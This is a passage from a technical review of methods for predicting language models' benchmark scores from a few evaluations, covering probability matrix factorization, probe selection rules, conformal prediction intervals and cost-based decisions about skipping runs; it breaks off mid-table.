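Zhao and colleagues use PMF's predictions to choose which evaluations to run next, a method they call active evaluation. They fit PMF to the known scores and measure how much the prediction for each missing score varies across the MCMC samples. They then run the model-benchmark pairs whose predictions vary most, add the results to the matrix, refit, and repeat until the budget runs out.

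The earlier worked example had three benchmarks with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25. Before a new model has any scores, its factor has a standard deviation of 1, so its predicted scores have standard deviations equal to the loadings, excluding noise. The first benchmark is the most uncertain, so it is the first to run. Its score reduces the factor's variance to 1/(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2, which leaves standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.40 for the second and third benchmarks, so the third is the next to run.

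This calculation doesn't use the model's actual scores. If the loadings are known exactly, a team can work out the whole order in which to run the benchmarks in advance, and it will be the same for every new model. In the Bayesian version the loadings are uncertain too, and each new score changes their estimates a little, so refitting can change the order.

Zhao and colleagues report that this rule reduced errors significantly faster than running pairs at random. But they wanted to fill in a matrix of 108 models, where running an uncertain pair at least removes that pair's own error. A team with one new model and money for five runs needs each run to improve its other predictions. A benchmark with few scores has an uncertain loading, which makes its predictions uncertain for every model. It can therefore rank near the top of the list even if its score would help little in predicting the others.

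### Choosing the probes that most reduce the error

Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose probes with a greedy search. They try each benchmark in turn as the only probe, hide all of a model's other scores, predict them with BenchPress, and repeat this for every model. They keep the benchmark with the lowest median error, then look for the best second probe to add to it, and so on up to ten, without reconsidering earlier choices.

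| Candidates | First five probes | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| 25 cheap benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

The greedy search seems to lose little accuracy. The best of all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks had an error of 4.47 points, only 0.08 lower than the greedy search's set. Among the 30 most promising benchmarks from the full list, an exhaustive search returned the same five as the greedy one.

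The errors are harder to interpret. In the main BenchPress test, the predictor had about 15 scores for each model and a median error of 4.63 points. Here it has at most five scores, yet its median error is lower. One reason is that this test hides none of the other models' scores, whereas the main test hid half of them. Another is that the median includes the probe scores, which count as zero error. With five probes on 84 models, these make up at most 420 of the 2,604 scores. If the other errors follow a bell curve, the median error for the scores BenchPress had to predict could be as high as 5.0 points.

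The search chose the probes and measured their error on the same matrix. To pick five from the full list, it compared 655 sets and kept the best at each step, so part of the low error is luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the figures don't estimate how well a fixed set would work on other models, and that the search should be repeated whenever the matrix changes.

A widely reported benchmark like GPQA Diamond also has an advantage as a probe over an equally good one with few scores, because a probe can help predict a model's other scores only if the model has a score on it. This matters less to a team that can run any probe it likes.

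The best probes also depend on whether the predictions are meant to rank models or to estimate their scores. For ranking, the search maximized the share of model pairs in the right order, and only pairs at least five points apart were counted. The first five probes selected were GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, Codeforces, DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro. Only GPQA Diamond and Codeforces are also in the set that minimizes error. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 78.9% with one probe to 86.3% with five and 88.9% with ten, again counting the probes' own scores as exact.

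### Why the most informative benchmark can be a poor probe

Smola approaches the problem from sensor placement, where engineers decide where to put a few thermometers so that they can infer the temperature everywhere else. A common method there is to choose the readings that carry the most information. Smola argues that this is the wrong aim for benchmarks, and illustrates it with an imaginary suite of seven:

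- three chemistry tests that are near-duplicates of each other
- two tests only weakly related to chemistry, which could be reading and logic
- a composite, which is a slightly noisy average of those two
- an outlier, unrelated to everything else

One measure of information is entropy, which is high when the chosen scores are hard to predict from each other. After choosing a chemistry test, a selector that maximizes entropy adds the outlier benchmark, because chemistry scores don't help predict it. But the outlier's score doesn't help predict any other benchmark either.

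Another measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the chosen scores reduces uncertainty about the rest. A selector using this measure picks the composite first because reading and logic together predict it almost perfectly, but being easy to predict doesn't make a benchmark a good predictor. By its third pick, the selector has added a second chemistry test, which is nearly useless once the first has been run.

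Facility location instead gives each benchmark a credit equal to its highest correlation with any chosen benchmark, or zero if that correlation is negative. Chosen benchmarks get a credit of 1. The selector adds whichever benchmark raises the total credit most. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other, 0.2 with both reading and logic, and 0.24 with the composite. Reading and logic correlate at 0.4 with each other, and each correlates at 0.83 with the composite. The table shows how much each candidate would add to the total.

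| Candidate | As first pick | After one chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| A chemistry test | 3.54 | 0.05 |
| The composite | 3.38 | 2.02 |
| Reading or logic | 2.83 | 1.59 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A chemistry test comes first because it covers the other two chemistry tests. A second chemistry test would then add only 0.05, so the composite comes next, covering reading and logic. The outlier adds exactly 1 at every step because it covers only itself.

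A closely related rule, explained variance, measures the share of each benchmark's variance that a regression on all the chosen probes would explain. It can account for probes that work well together, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same scores.

### Seven rules on eleven matrices

Smola tested seven selection rules on eleven score matrices by holding out about a tenth of the models, choosing the probes using the rest, and predicting the held-out models' other scores. The table shows the percentage of variance explained with five probes, averaged over 50 such splits. "Hub" picks the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with the others, and "PCA" picks those that best represent the main components.

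| Rule | MMLU's subjects | Text-embedding tests | Nine leaderboards | Earlier BenchPress matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 91.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 | 5.3 |
| Explained variance | 92.0 | 79.0 | 59.3 | −8.5 |
| Mutual information | 90.6 | 76.7 | 46.5 | −5.9 |
| Entropy | 91.3 | 74.6 | 50.3 | −30.0 |
| PCA | 90.7 | 75.5 | 48.3 | 6.0 |
| Hub | 87.5 | 68.7 | 48.1 | 3.2 |
| Random | 89.0 | 74.4 | 56.3 | 12.0 |

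Across all eleven matrices, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information, hub, PCA or random choice, and it was significantly better than each of them in about half to two thirds of the comparisons. Explained variance did better than facility location on a few dense matrices, by at most half a percentage point.

In the nine merged leaderboards, the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, resembles the composite in the chemistry example. Selecting by mutual information usually put it first. By the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explain 95% of its variance, but alone it explained only 17% of theirs. Selecting by explained variance usually put MMLU's astronomy section first, which alone explained 53% of the variance in the other benchmarks.

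The first version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it had beaten entropy when there were few probes. But all benchmarks tie on entropy for the first pick, and rounding errors had been breaking the tie. With a sensible tie-break, mutual information's advantage disappeared, and Smola withdrew the recommendation.

These results also raise doubts about running the most uncertain benchmark first, because that rule resembles entropy. The two differ in that Zhao and colleagues leave the noise out of their spread and refit after each batch of results. Nobody seems to have compared their rule with facility location on the same matrix.

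Smola made all these predictions with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, not matrix factorization. The method treats a model's standardized scores as a draw from this distribution, with correlations estimated from earlier models, and predicts each missing score as its expected value given the probe scores. This amounts to linear regression on the probe scores.

The Gaussian predictor did at least as well as low-rank completion on the three matrices with usable correlations. With facility location's five probes, a completion method based on repeated SVDs explained 90% of the variance on MMLU, 72% on the text-embedding tests and 56% on the merged leaderboards. These figures are 2 to 5 points lower than the Gaussian predictor's, though only the difference on MMLU was statistically significant. Soft-Impute did worse on all three. On the earlier BenchPress matrix, Soft-Impute explained more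 of the variance than the Gaussian predictor, 18% against 5%, but the results varied too much between splits to be sure that it is better there. Smola didn't test factorization with offsets, the form BenchPress uses.

### How much the choice matters

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their greedy probes clearly beat random ones, and concluded that the choice of probes matters far more than their number. On an earlier version of the same matrix, Smola found no selection rule that significantly beat random choice for any number of probes from 1 to 15.

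The main difference is probably that Smola scored the probes on models that had played no part in choosing them. For Smola's linear predictor, the BenchPress search amounts to maximizing explained variance, and on held-out models that rule did worse than guessing each benchmark's average. However, Smola's test is harsher than real use because a held-out model may lack published scores on some of the probes, while a team with a new model would run all five. Smola's matrix was also smaller, with 49 benchmarks instead of 133. When Smola estimated the correlations more simply, facility location explained 29% of the variance and random choice 23%, still not a significant difference. So there is little evidence that the BenchPress probes are much better than other broad benchmarks for a model outside the matrix.

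The choice of probes matters most when a team can run only a few. On the text-embedding tests, a single probe chosen by facility location explained 16 percentage points more variance than one chosen at random, but with five probes the difference was only 2 points.

Different sets of probes can also predict equally well. Smola repeatedly removed a fifth of the earlier models from the merged leaderboards and chose five probes again. The new sets had few benchmarks in common, but they predicted held-out models as well as the originals. A team can therefore use five probes that differ from a published list, as long as they cover different kinds of benchmark and many earlier models have scores on them.

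Cost is a stronger reason to prefer some benchmarks over others. Smola adapted facility location to a budget by adding the benchmark with the largest gain per unit of cost. A benchmark with a gain of 1.6 that costs $100 is therefore chosen before one with a gain of 2.0 that costs $500. On MMLU, with a budget of 1% of the questions (about 140), this method explained 84% of the variance, compared with 71% for random choice. Choosing by gain alone until the budget ran out explained only 37%, because the subjects with the largest gains had too many questions to fit.

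A benchmark's number of questions can be a misleading measure of what it costs to run. On HELM Lite, a suite of ten benchmarks, the number of questions correlated at only 0.14 with the number of tokens models had to process. For agent benchmarks, a team should use actual prices.

None of the five cheap probes in the BenchPress list is a long agent task, though those are the tasks a team would most like to predict rather than run. The median error over all 133 benchmarks doesn't show how well science questions and maths problems predict scores on such tasks, because only 26 of the benchmarks test agents and tool use.

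### Predicting 27 models from earlier releases

When a tester hides scores at random, the predictor can learn from models released after the one it is predicting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to the models released earlier, of which there were between 23 and 59. They then revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

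These figures make the predictions look better than they were, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 25 scores, so after ten are revealed, it has ten zeros and 15 real errors. The median is the 13th smallest of the 25, which is the third smallest real error, or about the 17th percentile of the real errors. The table gives the same calculation for three other models, assuming that BenchPress could predict every hidden score.

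| Model | Known scores | Reported median after ten (points) | Place among the real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 0.5 | smallest of 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 1.3 | 3rd smallest of 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 3.1 | 9th smallest of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 5.7 | 30th smallest of 69 |

The ten models with fewer than 30 scores have reported median errors between 0.5 and 2.1 points, while the other 17 have median errors between 1.9 and 5.7. The medians in the first group are probably lower because the zeros make up a larger share of the errors, not because models with few published scores are so much easier to predict.

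The reported errors can be roughly corrected by assuming that each model's real errors follow a bell curve and working out their median from the reported percentile. The typical error across the 27 models is then about 9.5 points after one score, 6 after five and 5.5 after ten. Even these figures may be slightly too low, because real errors include more large misses than a bell curve does. The first five scores still help a great deal, but most of the apparent improvement from five to ten comes from adding zeros.

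An error of about 6 points after five scores is still useful, since BenchPress learned only from older models and the five benchmarks were picked at random. Choosing them carefully might reduce the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report how well a simpler method does in this test, such as adjusting each benchmark's average for the new model's general strength, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from the latent factors.

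### Which models are easy to predict

Some models are much easier to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the reasons with the same kinds of test they used for benchmarks, again with a p-value threshold of 0.01.

| Comparison | p-value for the error in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the model's scores hidden instead of half | below 0.001 | Worse |
| All models with a correlation of 0.95 or more with the target removed | 0.004 | Worse |
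| Only the oldest third of models to learn from, instead of the middle third | 0.002 | Worse |
| Models with higher typical scores | below 0.001 | Easier |
| Reasoning models compared with others | 0.003 | Easier |
| All models from the same developer removed | 0.094 | No clear effect |
| Number of parameters (25 models) | 0.263 | No clear effect |

A new model's scores are easier to predict when the matrix includes a similar model or recent models. The recency test used the newest third of the models as targets, with three scores revealed for each. A matrix that nobody updates will therefore get worse at predicting new releases, even if all its scores are correct.

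The effects of a model's strength and type are harder to interpret. A strong model has many scores near 100, which leaves less room for a large prediction error. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also tend to be newer and stronger than other models. Neither result implies that a model stronger than all those in the matrix will be easy to predict.

Having a developer's other models in the data may matter more than the table suggests. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured errors as percentages of the true score, the effect of removing those models had a p-value of 0.011, just above their threshold. Smola held out whole families of related models and found that predictions were clearly worse on some matrices. On the text-embedding tests, five probes explained 62% of the variance for a typical held-out family, compared with 77% for models held out at random.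 The figure was 87% for one developer's models and 32% for another's. Predicting scores for a developer's first model is therefore riskier than for the fifth version of a well-known one.

### Models stronger than any before

Developers most want predictions for models that are better than earlier ones, but the methods are weakest for those models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They predicted a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the benchmark's questions and earlier models' answers to all of them. The baseline was the model's average score on a random sample of questions.

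When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, every method beat the plain average on more than half of the benchmarks. A regression on the answers to random questions cut the error by 37% on average. When the methods used only weaker models' results to predict the strongest models, most no longer beat the plain average, and no previously published method did so consistently. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method new to this field, was the exception, but its small advantage shrank as the new models got further ahead. It predicts the result on every question, then corrects the total by the average error on the questions that the model actually answered.

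This evidence is indirect for matrix completion, because Zhang and colleagues always had some answers from the benchmark they were predicting, and those answers could correct the predictor if it went wrong. A team that runs none of the benchmark has no such correction, so its predictions could be further off for a much stronger model.

Smola's tests by release date are closer to the problem of predicting a new model's scores. They used models released before a cutoff to estimate the correlations and choose the five probes, then predicted the scores of later models. The probes chosen by facility location explained 72% of the variance for later models on HELM Lite, 73% on the text-embedding tests and 74% on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, about as much as for random splits of the same models.

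Part of this success comes from how the test measures variance. Suppose earlier models averaged 50 on a benchmark, three new ones score 78, 80 and 82, and the predictor gives all three an 80. The predictions explain 99.7% of the variance around the old average of 50, but none of the variance around the new models' own average, because they don't distinguish between the three.

When Smola used the new models' own average as the baseline, facility location's result fell from 72% to 37% on HELM Lite and from 73% to about 52% on the text-embedding tests. On a set of Epoch AI benchmarks with a January 2025 cutoff, it fell from 64% to −96%, and no selection rule did better than guessing the new models' average. Five probes can show that a new generation of models is better overall but still predict poorly how its members differ.

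For a model far ahead of everything in the matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend observational scaling laws, which were designed for that case, over their own method. A team can recognize such a model from its probe scores. If it beats every earlier model on most of the probes, its factors lie outside the range that the loadings were fitted to, and each prediction is an extrapolation.

### Benchmarks that earlier models could not do

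The worst case is a benchmark on which all earlier models scored zero. Those scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the predictor can't standardize them, and their correlation with any other benchmark is undefined. They support only a prediction of zero, however well the new model does on the benchmarks you run.

Suppose a benchmark measures whether models can break into a simulated company network and counts only complete break-ins. If every earlier model has failed, the predictor forecasts 0% for the next one. If that model then succeeds in every run, the forecast is off by 100 percentage points.

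A few scores just above zero hardly help predict a new model's score. Suppose three earlier models scored 1%, 2% and 3%. Their logits have a mean of −3.99 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If the probes put a new model three standard deviations above average, a very large lead, the predicted logit is −2.60, or a score of 7%. A true score of 50% would be more than eight standard deviations above average. A steeper line would fit these scores almost as well, and the data can't show which line is right.

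Recording how many steps of an attack each model completes, as well as whether it finishes, can sometimes give earlier warning. Earlier models that never finish may still differ in how far they get, and those differences may correlate with their scores on other benchmarks. But if every earlier model fails at the first step, only running the test can show whether a new one will succeed.

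## Estimating the error of a single prediction

BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, but it predicts some cells almost exactly and misses others by 20 points. A team therefore needs an error estimate for each cell whose predicted score it plans to rely on. The estimate can use the spread of PMF's samples, the disagreement between different predictors, and the amount of related data in the matrix for the model and the benchmark.

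### The spread of PMF's samples

Zhao and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its standard deviation across the MCMC samples. They report that this standard deviation correlates with the actual errors, but they give no correlation coefficient and don't check how often an interval based on it contains the true score.

They also ranked the models on each data set after dropping the predictions with the widest spreads. With every prediction included, PMF with Bayesian priors and model features ranked the best model first on 69% of the data sets. This rose to 76% with only the most confident half of the predictions and 87% with the most confident 30%. Part of this gain is automatic, because a ranking with so few predictions depends almost entirely on measured scores. If 20% of the scores are hidden, keeping 30% of the predictions leaves only 6 predicted scores for every 80 measured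 ones.

Ranking cells by risk is a different task from giving intervals of the right width. If every prediction's true standard deviation is twice PMF's estimate, the ranking is perfect, but a nominal 90% interval contains the true score only 59% of the time. If every cell has a true standard deviation of 9 points and PMF's estimate is also 9 for each, the intervals have the right width, but the estimates can't be used to separate safe cells from risky ones.

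Zhao and colleagues' spread is probably too narrow to use for prediction intervals, because it leaves out the noise in the new score. In the earlier example of a model with two known scores, this noise raised the standard deviation from 4.9 to 9.0 points, so a 90% interval based on 4.9 points would contain the true score about 63% of the time.

### Errors that the spread leaves out

Adding the noise corrects the prediction interval's width only if PMF's assumptions hold. Gui, Barber and Ma (2023) warn in *Conformalized matrix completion* that intervals derived from a low-rank model depend heavily on the exact rank and on how often the noise takes extreme values.

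One weakness is that the standard deviation doesn't depend on the model's actual scores. If the model in the example had scored 1.2 and −0.7 on its two benchmarks instead of 1.2 and 0.7, a single factor would fit it badly, but the standard deviation of its predicted score on the third benchmark would still be 9.0 points. A fully Bayesian fit also estimates the noise variance, but if all cells share one variance, a single badly fitted model barely changes it.

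A benchmark that measures something new causes a similar problem. Suppose the factors leave 17% of the variance unexplained on nine of ten benchmarks and 97% on the tenth. The average is 25%, so PMF gives every score a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in standardized units. Even if the factors are known exactly, the 90% intervals contain about 95% of the scores on the nine ordinary benchmarks and only 60% on the tenth. Overall coverage is 92%, so checking coverage across all the cells together would not reveal the problem. Fitting too few factors has the same effect on any benchmark that depends on an omitted factor.

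Large errors can also be more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. An error of more than four standard deviations happens about once in 16,000 predictions if errors are Gaussian, but about once in 160 if they follow a heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Smola reports that statistical tests reject a Gaussian distribution for most benchmarks' scores. Smola's predictions don't require one, because the best linear prediction depends only on averages and correlations, but intervals calculated from a Gaussian distribution may be unreliable.

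### BenchPress's reliability estimator

Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate a prediction's error from past errors instead of deriving it from a model of the scores. They train a small neural network on BenchPress's errors on held-out scores. The network predicts the size of the error from 16 features, all of which are available before anyone runs the benchmark.

Eight features measure disagreement between predictions, four for each of two groups. One group comes from BenchPress with three different penalty weights, and the other from 12 other methods that fill every cell. The four features are the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation, the range of the middle 80% of predictions, and the distance between BenchPress's prediction and the group's median. Nine of the 12 other methods also fit two factors, and the remaining three average the scores of similar models. If a score depends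 on a third factor, most of these methods could give similar predictions that are all wrong.

The other eight features measure the cell's support in the matrix:

- the number of known scores for the model, and their median
- the number of known scores for the benchmark, their median and their standard deviation
- the model's correlation with its most similar model, and the number of benchmarks they share
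- the benchmark's correlation with its most similar benchmark

The network turns these features into a risk score for each cell. The table shows BenchPress's median error when Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the cells with the lowest risk scores.

| Cells kept | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| All | 4.6 |

The low errors in the most trusted 60% of cells imply much larger errors in the other 40%. If the errors in the trusted cells follow a bell curve with a median of 3.1 points, about 69% of them are below 4.6 points. Only half of all errors are below 4.6 points, so only about 22% of the errors in the other cells can be that low. If those errors also follow a bell curve, their median is about 11 points.

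The figure of 1.83 points may be slightly too low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained the network on 29 of their 30 random splits and tested it on the remaining one, but the same score is hidden in many of the splits. Unless they also removed these repeated scores, the training data included errors for most of the test scores, from slightly different fits.

The most trusted cells may be easy for any method to predict. The features include the spread of the benchmark's scores, and scores that vary little are easy to guess. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report the error of guessing each benchmark's average on the same cells, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from BenchPress.

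### Turning past errors into an interval

A risk score has no fixed relation to score points. Conformal calibration provides one by setting the width of the interval from errors on known scores. Gui and colleagues apply it to matrix completion, and it works with any predictor. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Hide some of the known scores, fit the predictor to the rest, and record the absolute errors on the hidden scores. Suppose there are ten, and the errors in order are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 19 points.
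2. Add one to the number of errors and multiply by the desired coverage. For 90%, this gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9.
3. Round up to 10 and take the tenth smallest error, which is 19 points.
4. Put the interval 19 points either side of each new prediction. A prediction of 62.6 gets an interval from 43.6 to 81.6.

Adding one counts the new cell's error, which brings the total to eleven. If that error is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. The interval therefore contains the true score with probability at least 10/11, or about 91%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

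For 80% coverage, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 rounds up to 9, so the ninth smallest error sets the interval at ±11 points. For 95% coverage, 11 × 0.95 = 10.45 rounds up to 11, but there are only ten errors, so no finite width is guaranteed to be enough. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors.

This version gives every cell an interval of the same width. To make the width vary, the tester divides each past error by the cell's risk score, finds the threshold for these ratios, and multiplies that threshold by the new cell's risk score. If the threshold is 2.5, a cell with a risk score of 2 gets ±5 points and a cell with a risk score of 8 gets ±20. PMF's standard deviation can serve as the risk score. If it is too small by the same factor for every cell, the ratios and their threshold are larger by that factor, so the intervals have the same width as they would with the correct standard deviation.

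Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated their intervals this way. The table shows the intervals' total width in points with the disagreement features alone, the support features alone, and both.

| Features | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Support | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

Adding the support features narrows the 90% interval by less than half a point, so disagreement between predictors contains most of the useful information. For a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 90% interval around the average would be about 49 points wide. An interval of 27 points is much narrower, but still too wide to distinguish a model that scores 55% from one that scores 65%.

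They report the widths of these 90% intervals but not their coverage, which is how often the intervals contained the actual score. They did measure the coverage of 80% intervals in a separate test on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. For each benchmark, they revealed a few scores, predicted ten others, and set the interval width using the errors on the other 22 benchmarks.

| Scores revealed | Median error (points) | Median width (points) | Coverage |
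|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 | 79.9% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 | 79.8% |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 80.0% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 | 79.8% |

Even with five scores, the intervals contain the true score almost exactly as often as they should, because they are wider when the benchmark has less data. These are all widely reported benchmarks, though, and less popular ones may behave differently.

### When new cells differ from old ones

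Conformal calibration requires the new cell to resemble the cells used for calibration, but it doesn't require a low-rank matrix or Gaussian noise. Even then, it guarantees coverage only on average. If one benchmark in six is unusual, for example, 90% intervals could contain 98% of the scores on ordinary benchmarks and 50% of the scores on unusual ones.

Observed cells also differ from missing ones, because popular models and benchmarks have more scores. Gui and colleagues correct for this by weighting each past error by (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that its cell was observed. A cell with a 1-in-2 chance of being observed gets a weight of 1, and one with a 1-in-20 chance gets a weight of 19.

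Suppose the two largest of the ten errors, 11 and 19 points, came from cells with a weight of 19, and the other eight came from cells with a weight of 1. The new cell also has a weight of 19. The total weight is 8 + 38 + 19 = 65, and the ten known errors account for 46 of it, or 71%. An interval of ±19 points is guaranteed to contain only about 71% of the missing scores, compared with 91% before weighting. To guarantee 90%, the tester needs more past errors from rarely observed cells.

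The tester has to estimate these probabilities, which is hard if developers withhold their worst results. Gui and colleagues show that errors in the estimates lower the guaranteed coverage.

A new generation of models breaks the assumption, and weighting by popularity doesn't fix this. The calibration errors come from older models, and predictions are likely to be worse for models beyond the range of the matrix. If the errors are normally distributed and grow by 50%, a 90% interval contains the true score only 73% of the time. If they double, coverage falls to 59%.

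For new models, a better calibration set would be the errors made in predicting earlier generations. The tester could fit the predictor to models released before a certain date, predict the models released in the following months, and repeat this for several dates. Errors on the same model tend to be correlated, so 200 errors from five models are much weaker evidence than 200 errors from 50 models. The method works only if the next generation is no harder to predict than the previous ones.

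### How many tasks a guarantee needs

In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study when a model's scores on some tasks can guarantee an interval for its score on a task it hasn't run. They assume that each score is the product of a model vector and a task vector plus noise, as in PMF. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve of some fixed width.

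If a model has been scored on fewer tasks than there are factors, those scores can't give a useful guarantee about the prediction error on unseen tasks. Suppose there are two factors, and the model has been scored on one task with loadings (1, 0). That score contains no information about the model's second factor. A new task with loadings (0, 1) depends only on the second factor, so the first score doesn't limit what the new score could be.

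PMF would still give a finite interval here because, under its prior, the second factor is probably close to average. That interval can be right on average over many models, whereas Karuturi and colleagues want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being typical. Their result is therefore compatible with a single benchmark predicting many others well.

With enough tasks, the width of the guaranteed interval is proportional to

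σ√k / σₘᵢₙ(V)

where σ measures the size of the noise, k is apparently the number of tasks run, and V is the table of those tasks' loadings. The quantity σₘᵢₙ(V) is the table's smallest singular value, which is low if the tasks hardly distinguish one of the factors from the others. Two tasks with loadings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a smallest singular value of 1. For (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2), which are nearly duplicates, it is 0.14, so the guaranteed interval is seven times as wide. The second pair measures the first factor well, but reveals the second only through a small difference between two noisy scores.

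Karuturi and colleagues tested the theory on 157 language models and 86 tasks, with an effective rank of 8. They chose tasks whose loadings together cover the factors as well as possible. The resulting 95% intervals had coverage within 0.8 percentage points of the target and were half as wide as those from randomly chosen tasks.

Real matrices meet the assumptions only approximately. Sub-Gaussian noise is the easiest assumption to justify, because a percentage can't be off by more than 100 points, and bounded errors are always sub-Gaussian for some width. An exact rank is harder to justify. In Smola's matrices, the leading two to eight components explained 90% of the variance. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the other 10% corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and some of it may come from weaker factors rather than noise.

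The task vectors are another difficulty because a tester would probably have to estimate them. Karuturi and colleagues call the interval an "oracle" certificate, which usually means that its formula uses unknown quantities. Some of BenchPress's loadings come from only eight scores, so the estimates could be far off. And if public benchmarks really have eight factors, BenchPress's five probes are too few for this kind of guarantee, however good its typical predictions are.

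In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study the same question without a score matrix. They find that when tests are drawn from several environments, the amount of data required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

### Adding a few real questions

Running a small random sample of the benchmark's questions gives evidence that doesn't depend on the matrix. The standard way to combine it with the prediction is to weight each by its precision:

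combined score = (prediction/s₁² + sample score/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If the prediction has a standard error of s₁ and the sample score has a standard error of s₂, the combined score has a standard error of 1/√(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

The team can combine the prediction of 62.6 points, which has a standard error of 9.0, with the score on a small sample of questions. It runs 50 random questions and the model gets 27 right, which is 54% with a standard error of 7.0. The precisions are 0.0123 and 0.0201, so the prediction gets 38% of the weight and the sample gets 62%. The combined score is 57.3, with a standard error of 5.5. The team would need about 81 questions to reach that accuracy by sampling alone, so using the prediction saves the team about 31 questions.

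The benefit depends on an accurate error estimate. If the prediction's true standard error is 18 points and the team still gives it 38% of the weight, the combined score has an error of 8.1 points, which is larger than the error of the sample alone. The team can also use the sample to check the prediction, because the difference between the two scores should have a standard deviation of √(9.0² + 7.0²) = 11.4 points. The observed difference of 8.6 points is unremarkable, but a difference of 30 would be strong evidence that the prediction or its error estimate is wrong.

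Zhao and colleagues tested such a combination, using PMF where its spread was narrow and the sample where the spread was wide. The table shows the RMSE on accuracy, in points. PMF alone had an RMSE of 7.4.

| Questions sampled | Sample alone | Plain average with PMF | Weighted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.0 | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 15.2 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 15% | 12.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted combination was always the most accurate, but it was only about half a point better than PMF alone. The samples were very small, since many of the data sets have 100 questions or fewer. Each MMMU subject has 30, so a 10% sample of one subject is three questions. PMF alone had an error of 7.4 points and the sample alone had an error of 15.2. Ideal weighting of independent estimates with those errors would give an error of about 6.7, so the actual 6.9 is close to the best possible. A plain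 average with a 5% or 10% sample was worse than PMF alone, because it gave the noisy sample half the weight.

The gain was larger for BARTScore, where PMF and the sample were about equally accurate. With a 10% sample, their errors were 0.459 and 0.444, and the weighted combination lowered the error to 0.313. Choosing the questions by their content instead of at random made little difference to the combined results.

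Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets a version of this problem for individual questions. Entrants' programs predict the probability that an AI system will answer each question on an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, first with none of the system's marked answers on that benchmark, and then with 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), so always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The organizers also measure whether, for example, systems correctly answer 80% of the questions given a probability of 80%.

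A team that samples questions should decide in advance how many to run. Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out in *CELEUS* that ordinary 95% intervals can lose their stated coverage if testers run a few questions at a time and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. An early run of correct answers, for example, makes the estimated standard error too small, so the team is most likely to stop when the sample is misleading. To stop early, the team needs intervals that stay valid however often it checks them.

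## Deciding whether to skip the evaluation

A team can turn an error estimate into a decision with a simple rule. It should skip the run if

P × L < C

where P is the chance that the true score would change the team's decision, L is the cost of the wrong decision, and C is the cost of the run. If the team would do the same thing whatever the score, P is zero and there is no reason to run the benchmark, however poor the prediction.

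The new model in the earlier example has a predicted score of 62.6 with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Suppose a team will adopt it only if it scores at least 70. That threshold is 7.4 points, or 0.82 standard deviations, above the prediction, so the model has about a 21% chance of reaching it. For a threshold of 85, the chance is 0.6%. In the table, a run costs $1,000, and the break-even cost is the value of L at which running and skipping are equally good. The last two columns show the results for a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

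| Threshold | Chance (9.0) | Break-even cost (9.0) | Chance (13.5) | Break-even cost (13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 39% | $2,500 | 43% | $2,300 |
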